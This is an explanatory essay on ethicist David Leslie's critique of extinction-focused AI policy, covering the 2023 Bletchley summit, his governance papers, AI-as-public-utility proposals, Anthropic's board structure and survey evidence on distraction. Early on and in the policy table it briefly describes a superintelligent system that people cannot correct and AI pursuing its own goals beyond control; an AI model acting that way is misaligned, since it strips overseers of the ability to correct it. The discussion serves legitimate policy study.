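# David Leslie's critique of existential-risk and "frontier AI" narratives

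## David Leslie and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

David Leslie is an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London who writes guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) for governments and international bodies. He and his colleagues argue that AI policy has focused too much on the possibility that future systems will wipe out humanity, and too little on the harms that AI does now and on who controls it. Much of the dispute concerns the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

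An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. In a common argument linking superintelligence to existential risk, a developer gives a system a goal that leaves out something people value. People notice and correct the problem in a weak system, but they may be unable to do so in a superintelligent one. Others worry more about people who would use powerful systems to make weapons.

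For the summit, the British government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the best existing ones at a wide variety of tasks (quoted in Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*). The boundary moves as models improve, so the frontier models of November 2023 are no longer frontier models in 2026. Foundation models are models that developers train on very broad data to serve as the base for many applications. Frontier models are generally foundation models, but many foundation models are well behind the frontier, and much of the AI that affects people's lives is neither. For example, a local council that scores benefit claims with a small statistical model may treat claimants unfairly. Leslie had spent years working on such ordinary systems before the summit.

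### Leslie's work for public bodies

Leslie taught at Princeton, Yale and Harvard before he moved into AI policy, according to his SXSW London speaker biography. He wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), the UK government's official guidance on how public bodies should design and use AI. The guide had "safety" in its title four years before the Bletchley Park summit, and it covered whatever AI systems the public sector used, including simple ones. In 2020 he was a principal co-author of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) issued jointly with the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI). He also published an explainer on bias in facial recognition that year to support a BBC investigation.

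His other main client has been the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. He sat on the bureau of its first, temporary committee on AI in 2021 and 2022. In 2022 the Council appointed him specialist adviser to the successor body, the Committee on AI, for which he led the writing of the first draft of HUDERIA, an impact assessment to accompany the Council's AI treaty. Queen Mary University of London's *Council of Europe collaboration* describes the method. An organisation first analyses the risks of the context in which it means to use a system. It consults stakeholders, assesses the likely effects on human rights and plans how to reduce the bad ones. It then revisits the assessment at intervals, because the technology and its surroundings change. The committee was still developing the method under a work plan for 2025 and 2026.

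HUDERIA assesses an AI system in the setting where it is used. The same model could pass in one place and fail in another, since much of the danger depends on who uses it, on whom, and what redress those people have. A laboratory test of a model's abilities would miss most of that, but it would catch things HUDERIA might not, such as a dangerous ability that no one has yet used. The two approaches can coexist, but they compete for the same officials' time, and Leslie's dispute with the summit's agenda is roughly about that competition.

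Leslie remains Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London's Digital Environment Research Institute. In 2026 he is probably also still Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research at the Turing, a title he has long held. One version of his Queen Mary staff profile, *Professor David Leslie*, lists the Turing post, but another version, with publications up to 2026, omits it. The omission is weak evidence that he has left, and AI Standards Hub's undated staff list, *The Alan Turing Institute*, still gives him the title.

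The research interests listed in the same profile show that Leslie also takes long-term, planetary-scale consequences seriously. He asks how AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering, whose effects can reach across the biosphere and through history, strain the norms by which people now regulate their conduct. His doubts about one account of such consequences go back at least to October 2019, when he wrote a critical review in *Nature* of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

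### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Concern about extinction from AI moved from specialist books into front-page politics in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whom Goudarzi (2023) called a godfather of AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Critics often described the warning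 as one spread by technology companies, but the signatories also included people from well outside the industry, among them the climate writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that the statement did not explain how extinction would happen. Unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not kill eight billion people, Cristianini said, so the signatories owed the public a specific account of what would. This comment appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. In the same collection, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Turing and a colleague of Leslie's, called the warnings a "distraction technique". Aitken argued that presenting AI itself as the danger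 shifts attention to hypothetical machines and away from the companies that design and sell the real ones, just as governments are deciding how to regulate them.

This is an early and blunt form of the distraction claim, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to harms AI already causes. Aitken's version claims both that companies want this diversion and that it happens. The diversion could happen even if every signatory was sincere. Aitken offered no measurements to support either claim, which is normal for a press comment written within hours.

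Leslie is not among the respondents, so Aitken's words can't be taken as his. Opinion among the people around Leslie was mixed. Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary, thought that existential risk should "be discussed and mitigated" but put fake content, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies ahead of it. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds, then on secondment to the Turing, did not think human-level AI was imminent, but thought planning for much more powerful systems should begin at once.

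In a speech on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued against rushing to legislate for a technology that governments did not yet understand. He preferred to build expertise inside the state, and pointed to £100 million already invested in a taskforce on AI safety. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. Its stated remit included present harms, running "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks", as quoted by Computer Weekly.

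The summit opened the following week at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where Alan Turing and others broke the Enigma code. About 100 people attended, according to Wodecki (2023) in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*. Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission and Vice President Kamala Harris the United States. The San Juan Daily Star described a gathering of states, companies, researchers and civil society groups that Sunak hoped would start work on global safety standards. Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners had told Sunak in an open letter that the guest list was too narrow and the agenda too speculative. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

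The official programme focused on frontier AI. In the chair's summary, the UK government's objectives included the measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer, and joint research on evaluating what models can do. The government also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair an international scientific report on frontier AI. South Korea and France were to host the next summits.

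The main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. It opened with existing uses and harms of AI, contrary to the picture of a meeting that ignored the present. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted this, although that group had helped to coordinate the critical open letter. The signatories acknowledged significant risks in daily life and named human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention. In the same sentence that recognised these everyday harms, the governments left them largely to other bodies, saying that they "welcome relevant international efforts" in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives" (quoted in *After the Summit*, 2023).

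One can defend that as a sensible division of labour, since two days of talks cannot cover everything and the Council of Europe, where Leslie was drafting his impact assessment, was one of those existing forums. Even so, frontier AI got the prime minister's attention, the press coverage and a new institute. We cannot tell from the declaration whether the other forums lost anything as a result.

### The event at Queen Mary

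On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Leslie led a public event in east London as part of the AI Fringe, a programme of talks that ran alongside the summit and covered a much wider range of subjects. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* includes, for example, law professor Marion Oswald's observation that misuse of AI can come from legitimate users who do not understand a statistical tool's output. Such misuse need not involve a rogue actor or a frontier model.

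The Queen Mary event was titled "AI at a Turning Point", with a subtitle about how the governance of AI could become fairer. Queen Mary organised it with the Turing, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and a think tank, Big Innovation Centre. In their announcement, Big Innovation Centre's *AI at a Turning Point*, the organisers quoted the government's ambition to make frontier AI safe and to spread its benefits to all nations, and remarked that this had proved hard in an industry shaped by "prevailing power asymmetries" and old inequalities. They asked how communities could realise the benefits of AI under present political and economic conditions, and how the existing arrangement of "geopolitics, digital infrastructure, and economic power" could be changed to serve the public interest better.

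These questions concern power and resemble those Leslie pursued with co-authors in 2024, but four institutions issued the text and no individual signed it. The text used the government's term "frontier AI", in quotation marks. The organisers promised to examine the risks and benefits of such AI from several disciplines and parts of the world, and they did not mention extinction.

Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gave the opening keynote. Ramos spoke of a world with a "high concentration of computer capacity, skills, infrastructure, energy" and argued that inequality at this upstream end feeds inequality further down. Of all the remarks that the university published from the day, this comes closest to the theme of who controls AI, and it is hers. The sessions then went through three subjects:

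- **Children's rights.** Baroness Beeban Kidron, a campaigner and member of the House of Lords, called it "a glaring omission" that AI summits did not put children's needs at their centre. Kidron's examples were all current: the allocation of benefits, the assumptions in policing tools, and people who scrape children's pictures from the web to create abuse material.
- **Data justice.** The term refers to fairness in how institutions collect data about people, represent them through it and treat them on the strength of it. The panel applied the idea to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.
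- **Inclusive international governance.** This panel dealt with technical standards and evaluation methods for foundation models, and with how affected communities around the world could have a say in them, as AI Standards Hub's *AI at a turning point* describes. It was the session nearest to the summit's own business.

The day closed with the launch of *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, a series of eight workbooks for the public sector. The government had asked for them in its National AI Strategy to update the official guidance on AI ethics and safety, the subject of Leslie's 2019 guide. The publication list *David Leslie* has several of them as preprints from 2024, including *AI Fairness in Practice* and *AI Sustainability in Practice*. The launch was the longest session of the day, at about 54 minutes, judging by the timestamps in Queen Mary University of London's *Featured news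 stories*. The label of outsider fits Leslie awkwardly, because on the day he hosted an alternative to the government's summit, he also launched guidance that the same government had requested.

Leslie and Cosmina Dorobantu opened the event with about seven minutes of remarks. Queen Mary University of London published no transcript with the public recording, and the written accounts do not identify any quotation as coming from those remarks. The comments from Leslie that the university did publish are about children. He said "there hasn't been enough attention paid" to the ethics of AI systems that affect them, and even less to age-appropriate design, the practice of building a service around what children of a given age need and can understand. "It's like a ticking timebomb," he said. He added that the day had brought people together to work out "a roadmap for responsible development". *Children's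 rights and inequality 'firmly on the AI agenda'*, a report by Child in the City for people who work on urban policy for children, included the same comment on children and nothing from him on extinction.

The published remarks show only that in November 2023 Leslie thought AI's effects on children were urgent and neglected, not that he blamed the neglect on talk of extinction. The university itself contrasted the event with the summit, describing the day's topics as ethical issues that the government had left off its agenda.

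A few months later, Leslie helped launch a Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory at a UNESCO forum in Slovenia. Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory* credited him with a broader warning of "a ticking time bomb" if world leaders failed to deal with the ethics of AI in general. Its direct quotations from him are milder. Leslie hoped the observatory would amplify "the voices of those who have not yet sufficiently been included" in international discussion of AI, and would help people use its "extraordinary potential" safely and fairly. His case against the extinction narrative itself appears in the essays and the literature review that he and his colleagues published in 2024.

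## Leslie's argument about who controls AI

Leslie and his colleagues made their main argument about control in two papers for a 2024 special issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review* on generative AI. In *Future Shock*, Leslie and Perini (2024) explain why governments were so badly prepared for the technology. In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues discuss who should decide its future. The second paper has 17 authors, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the doctoral student Mackenzie Jorgensen. Jorgensen recalled in STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen co-authors paper accepted into the Harvard Data Science Review* (2024) that the Turing's data ethics group met to discuss the new models after the boom in large language models, and that the discussion soon became a paper. Its claims are therefore the group's, and Leslie alone might have put some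 of them differently.

### Why governments were unprepared

The phrase "future shock" comes from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book of that name, about people who struggle to adapt when change comes too fast. Leslie and Perini apply it to governments. They describe a governance crisis in which the public grew more worried about the hasty roll-out of generative AI, while governments had no effective rules for acting on that worry. The crisis arose even though companies, academics, officials and campaigners had already put a good deal of work into standards and policies for responsible AI.

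Part of the explanation is weak enforcement. Many countries had copyright and data protection laws that bear on how companies collect training data, but they enforced them unevenly, and regulators' limited expertise in AI made this worse. If a company has trained a model on people's medical details, for example, a data protection authority can act only if its staff know how to find out what went into the model.

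Leslie and Perini also point to a "democratic deficit" in the making of technical standards, the detailed documents on how to test or build a system. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, use the same term. They explain that developing AI involves many choices about values, and that if governments rely too heavily on industry for standards, private actors make those choices without answering to voters. A standard for hiring software, for example, might have to set how far error rates may differ between men and women, which is a decision about fairness even though it looks like engineering. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so accepting this part of the diagnosis does not require opposing the industry. As a remedy, however, Hadfield and Clark propose something quite different from Leslie. They want governments to license private regulators and require AI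 companies to buy oversight from them.

The last items on the list are ethics washing and deregulation. Companies engage in ethics washing when they advertise principles or advisory boards to look responsible and delay binding rules. Leslie and Perini add that states helped companies escape regulation.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A government can hire experts, as Britain set out to do with its AI Safety Institute, although the institute was not responsible for enforcing data protection law. More funding won't help much if a government prefers not to regulate.

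### How growth concentrated control

Leslie and Perini describe two kinds of growth that made the problem of weak institutions worse. Model scaling means that developers build bigger models and train them with more computing power on more data, too much for anyone to read through. The models become harder to understand, gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, and cost exponentially more. Industrial scaling means that companies put these models into commercial products very quickly. A flaw in one model can then affect many people at once, and Leslie and Perini expected misuse and knock-on effects across society, the economy and the natural world.

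Scaling makes training more expensive, so fewer organisations can pay for it, and those few gain more influence over what everyone else uses. *Artificial Power*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, likewise argues that building bigger models requires enormous resources, which AI companies own and control. Leslie and Perini write that a handful of firms controlled the data, computing power and skills behind foundation models, and that market goals led them to hurry. They warn that this concentration could reinforce itself if nobody checked it.

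Leslie does not dismiss large-scale danger. He and Perini accept that scaling gives models unforeseen abilities, which is also a premise of many arguments for existential risk, and they write of risks at the level of the biosphere. They differ from the extinction statement mostly in what they think drives the danger. They blame companies in a hurry and states that failed to stop them.

It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Comparing places where people use much the same models under different laws could help. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, while the United States combines voluntary federal standards with a patchwork of state laws, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). If Europeans suffer clearly fewer harms from the same products, missing safeguards probably contributed a lot. If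 not, scale and concentration would look more important. The Act is still too new for that comparison to show much.

### Who has their hands on the wheel

Leslie, Ashurst and their co-authors begin in the autumn of 2023, when officials at Bletchley Park and in the Hiroshima Process (an AI initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies) described humanity as standing at a crossroads between great public benefit and perhaps irreparable harm. The officials then agreed on voluntary commitments, codes of conduct without legal force and safety institutes with few powers. Leslie and colleagues judge these results "vastly out of sync" with the problem the officials had described.

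The mismatch has lasted. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that by March 2026 the series of AI summits had still produced only soft law, meaning agreements that no court can enforce, and no binding standards across borders. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will agree that the measures were feeble and ask for much tougher ones, while a sceptic may conclude from the same record that the politicians never believed their own speeches.

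Leslie and colleagues' third lesson is that the talk of a crossroads left out the question "Who actually has their hands on the wheel?" In their view, a small number of people do most of the choosing, though the crossroads image implies that humanity does. They divide the question into who sets the agenda, who controls the means of producing frontier AI, and who gains or suffers from the results.

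Agenda-setting power is the power to decide which questions people discuss and which technologies get built. It is easy to overlook because it often leaves no decision to protest against. For example, a company may never consider building a cheap translation tool for a language with few speakers. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a similar point about government in 1962, arguing that people who can keep an issue off the agenda have power even if they never win a vote on it.

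There is some evidence that framing AI as a threat changed policy. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) analysed British policy and found that the UK changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the idea of a threat to humanity. This supports the part of the claim that concerns discussion, but it doesn't show who had the power to choose the frame, since researchers, campaigners and company executives all promoted it.

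The authors think their questions "cut much deeper" than those about unforeseen capabilities or pre-deployment testing, in which evaluators examine a model before its developer releases it. By the time a model reaches the evaluators, the developer has already chosen what to build, what data to use and which customers to serve. The evaluators can find that the model gives dangerous help with chemistry, but they are in no position to say that the same computing power would have been better spent on something else, or that the people who will live with the product should have had a say.

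The argument supports calling questions of control "deeper" than questions of testing in the sense that they come earlier, but it does not show that they are more urgent. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, it is very important that somebody finds out before release, even if a publicly owned laboratory built it.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the two papers give roughly the following argument.

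1. A few companies control the data, computing power and expertise that foundation models require.
2. That control lets them decide which systems to build, how fast, and for whom.
3. They decide largely on commercial grounds, and existing laws, regulators and standards do little to restrain them.
4. The decisions affect nearly everyone, and people should have a say in decisions that shape their common future.

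So, the authors conclude, society should bring the development of AI under democratic control.

The fourth premise is moral, and the argument depends heavily on it. We do not normally vote on new products, even influential ones. We choose whether to buy them, and the law deals with the harmful ones. The authors' best reply is probably that people often cannot refuse AI. Job applicants cannot choose the software an employer uses to sort applications, or benefits claimants how the benefits office works.

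The first premise fits frontier models much better than it fits the small systems on which Leslie built his career. A local council can score benefit claims without involving a technology giant, and it can treat claimants unfairly even though it already answers to voters. Democratic control of the body that uses a system is therefore not enough to make the system fair. The remedy is more likely to be a better impact assessment and a working appeals process than a change in who controls AI.

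### AI as a global public utility

As a remedy, Leslie and colleagues propose rethinking the political economy of AI so that AI becomes a "global public utility". They attach three conditions: democratic control, a community-led agenda, and regulation centred on society.

A public utility is a business that supplies something essential, such as water or electricity. Its fixed costs are usually so high that competition works badly, so the state regulates its prices and requires it to serve everyone. AI is similar in that training a leading model is very expensive and many other businesses depend on the result. But several companies compete to supply AI, and their products differ in ways that units of electricity do not. Leslie and colleagues' proposal also goes well beyond ordinary utility regulation, because they want communities to help decide what AI is for, whereas an electricity regulator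 doesn't need to consider how electricity is used.

The formula leaves open who would own AI. A utility can belong to a city, a state or private shareholders. In England, for example, private companies supply water and a regulator limits what they charge. "Democratic control" could therefore mean that governments own the laboratories, or that they leave them in private hands and supervise them closely. The formula also leaves open which part of AI would be the utility. The chips and data centres are most like a power grid, while a chatbot has little in common with one.

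Julie Cohen, a Georgetown law professor who also considers how well the idea of a public utility suits generative AI, raises a problem that none of these choices would solve. She points out that developers train models on material from online platforms whose owners built them to study and exploit users' behaviour, and that these platforms encourage particular kinds of content. A publicly run model trained on the same material would presumably have the same tendencies, so a government that wanted better AI would have to reform data collection too.

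Making the utility global would be harder still, because voters elect national governments and no body exists that could run a utility on behalf of everyone. A limited set of actors controls international AI governance, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a chapter on the position of countries outside the West. The chapter describes a cycle in which investment brings influence over the rules, and that influence brings more investment. Unless this is addressed, a global utility could leave a few rich states governing AI for the rest.

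The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a more definite proposal in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024). He suggests that the US government fund its own foundation models and offer them as a public service, run by a transparent, accountable agency. The government would decide, with public participation, how to design, train and deploy the models, and could settle questions such as the use of copyrighted works. Private companies would continue to operate, but to compete they would have to match the public models on price, quality and ethics.

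Schneier's plan specifies who pays, who runs the service and what happens to the private companies, but it is less ambitious because it covers one country and leaves the companies free to set their own agendas. Cost is also a serious obstacle. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A public laboratory that stayed some way behind the frontier would be cheaper and could still serve schools, hospitals and researchers. But it would have much less influence over the most capable systems, which are the ones Leslie and colleagues were writing about.

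### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company is a good test case for the question of who decides because its structure separates ownership from voting to an unusual degree.

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of them, and shareholders elect the other three. A single share owned by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote for those three, and all the ordinary shares together carry the rest. Anthropic warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4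 per cent of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

If a government bought every ordinary share in Anthropic to bring it under democratic control, it still could not choose any directors as long as most of the founders agreed among themselves. It would have to legislate instead, which suggests that the authors' third condition, regulation, would do more than a public stake in the company.

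The Trust is meant to stop commercial pressure from controlling the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested and gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. But the existing trustees choose new ones and can renew their own annual terms without limit. Humanity, the intended beneficiary, has no vote. A supporter can reasonably argue that disinterested experts may well look after the public better than shareholders or politicians would. This defends how the trustees are likely to decide, but doesn't answer Leslie and colleagues' complaint about who gets to decide.

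Control comes from contracts as well as votes. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### What follows for existential risk

None of the four premises is about extinction, and all of them would hold even if superintelligence were impossible. A few companies would still control foundation models, and the case for giving the public a say would be just as good. The premises would also hold if superintelligence were likely and hard to control, though the fourth would matter more because the decisions would affect whether people survived. The argument therefore doesn't help determine which of these scenarios is true. To show that existential risk is small, one would have to argue about the technology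 itself, for instance that developers will always be able to notice and correct a system that goes wrong.

If companies talk about extinction because it suits them, as Aitken suspected, that is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but their motives do not affect whether the underlying argument is sound.

Leslie has treated severe risks as real. In June 2024 he led the launch of the policy forum of the special issue that carried both papers. Queen Mary University of London reported that the panellists called for regulation in the public interest and investment in AI safety research, and that Leslie singled out the possible use of generative AI as a weapon as needing immediate attention.

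Others have connected the two concerns more directly. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, opens with OpenAI's own report that its models were close to giving novices real help in creating known biological threats. It treats this danger as a reason for public control and recommends that governments regulate AI as a utility.

The two aims can also conflict. A utility normally has to serve everyone, while a government that fears biological weapons may want to keep some AI abilities away from most people. Voters might prefer cheap and powerful AI to cautious AI. Public ownership also does not prevent accidents, so whoever controls a dangerous technology still has to know how to make it safe. In 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a site in the north of England that belonged to the British state.

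Leslie and colleagues set the two concerns against each other at one point, complaining that capability risks and pre-deployment testing "took up much of the oxygen" at the Bletchley summit. This is a claim about attention, so one can check it only by looking at what people attend to.

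## Do extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

Warnings of extinction could change what researchers study, what the public worries about, or what governments do, but a change in one doesn't necessarily change the others. For example, a voter can worry about both biased hiring software and extinction, while a minister who has parliamentary time for only one AI bill has to choose between them.

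Leslie and his colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that there is a "visibility gap", their term for a mismatch between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks policymakers discuss. The second is that policymakers overlook the documented harms because they are occupied with talk of extinction. The first could be true without the second, since governments were slow to deal with unfair software long before extinction warnings were widely reported, and they might have stayed slow anyway.

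### What researchers study

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell et al., 2024) describes the visibility gap through a literature review. Leslie is the last of its twelve authors, who also include Perini and Aitken. The paper says that the focus on technical safety and catastrophe in forums such as the Bletchley summit has tended to "draw attention away from very pressing social and ethical challenges".

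The team began with eight papers on the harms of algorithms, then traced the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. This "snowball" search found 64 papers. A search of five academic databases found 114, of which 11 were already in the snowball set, for a total of 167. The researchers took keywords from each abstract, grouped them into 14 categories of risk and harm, and recorded whether each paper implied effects on individuals, society or the biosphere. A paper could count in several categories and at several levels. Half of the categories are listed below.

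| Category | Individual | Social | Biospheric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | 27 | 0 |
| Systemic social and economic harm | 18 | 24 | 1 |
| Environmental effects | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Misuse | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Extreme or catastrophic risk | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At the individual level, then, 42.5 per cent of the papers dealt with bias and 1.2 per cent with extreme or catastrophic risk.

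The review uses the example of biased images to show how the three levels connect. Suppose an image generator keeps drawing members of some minority as criminals. One such picture may insult or misrepresent a particular person, which is an individual harm. Millions of them can change how a society sees the whole group, including members who have never used the software. Producing that many images also takes a lot of computing, which affects the biosphere through the energy and water it uses.

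The step from individual to social harm is useful because someone who checks pictures one at a time could find each tolerable and miss the pattern. The step to the biosphere is more strained, because a fair picture uses as much electricity as a biased one. The environmental harm comes from image generation in general, and the team placed none of the bias papers at the biospheric level.

The biospheric figure for misuse is probably a mistake. It repeats the figure for environmental effects in the row above. The review's appendix counts 19 misuse papers in total, so the figure would mean that all of them raised harm to the biosphere, even though some are about surveillance or violent content and only 13 raised harm to individuals. A mistake here would not affect the comparison between bias and catastrophe.

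That comparison has other weaknesses. The counts measure how much academics write about a subject, not how likely or severe the harm is. Bias is also relatively easy to study because, unlike extinction, it can be tested by experiment. A researcher can ask a public chatbot a few thousand questions and count the stereotypes in its answers.

The database search also made papers on existential risk harder to find. It combined terms such as "foundation model" and "large language model" with "risk", "harm" or "ethic", but did not include "existential", "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person across most tasks). A paper on how people might lose control of a superintelligent system would have turned up only if it mentioned one of the chosen kinds of model. The team also left out books, commentary and grey literature (reports that institutes and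 companies publish themselves). Much of the argument about existential risk appeared in these sources, including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

The categories lower the count further. The team put biological misuse under "misuse" and hacking under "cybersecurity", although people who worry about existential risk often have engineered pandemics in mind. The figure of two papers therefore understates academic interest in possible causes of catastrophe. Even so, a better search would have had to find dozens more papers to match the number on bias.

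Researchers plainly had not neglected bias, which is evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracted them. But the review's database search ended in July 2023, about two months after the extinction statement, and the newest paper in its snowball set dates from October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Academic papers take longer than that to write, so the review can't show how the events of 2023 affected research.

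Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that speculative risks dominated the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process, but they counted no policy documents, so they measured only one side of the visibility gap they describe.

### What the public worries about

The evidence on public opinion is much better. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

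The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three studies, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

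The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, readers of these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points, although worry about present harms should have fallen if the distraction claim were right. The corresponding rise in the third study was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

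One result did go the way critics would expect. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When the larger third study repeated the question, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. The drop in the second study was probably a fluke, though a small effect of this kind remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

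In the third study, participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and more within AI's power to cause. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary sympathetic to concern about existential risk, treats the experiments as decisive and concludes that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful. In a statement from the University of Zurich, she said only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

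Her caution is right, because the experiments tested only a few minutes of reading, and years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, participants can give both dangers a high rating without giving anything up, while a government cannot use the same money or staff time for both. Officials also hear from lobbyists, executives and scientific advisers, and might drop a subject that most voters still care about. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas as open questions.

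Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. Some of the authors work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy, so they had no obvious motive to understate how well such messages work. If they are right, any distraction from present harms probably occurs among officials rather than the public.

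### What governments do

A count of policy documents would measure the half of the visibility gap that the 2024 review left out. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide one for the United States in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 proposed and adopted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it also described specific measures in some detail.

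| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 |

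These numbers support part of Leslie and his colleagues' argument. More federal documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, whereas in the academic review bias came up far more often than anything similar to dangerous capabilities. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but the difference is in the direction the visibility gap predicts. The subjects Leslie cares about most, who holds power over AI and how it affects the environment, get almost no detailed treatment.

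However, the documents don't show a government preoccupied with extinction. The risk closest to the classic story of a machine escaping control appears in 38 of them. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many, and ordinary security in far more than either. This fits the review's criticism of a narrow, technical idea of safety better than its criticism of speculation.

Hung and colleagues warn that their collection mostly leaves out general laws. An American employer who discriminates using software may break a civil rights law that never mentions AI, so a low count does not prove a lack of protection. The count also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it relies on an AI model to classify the documents. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, who ran the model on about 1,000 mainly American documents, found that it tended to report coverage where there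 was little. That bias would make the neglect of power and the environment look smaller than it is.

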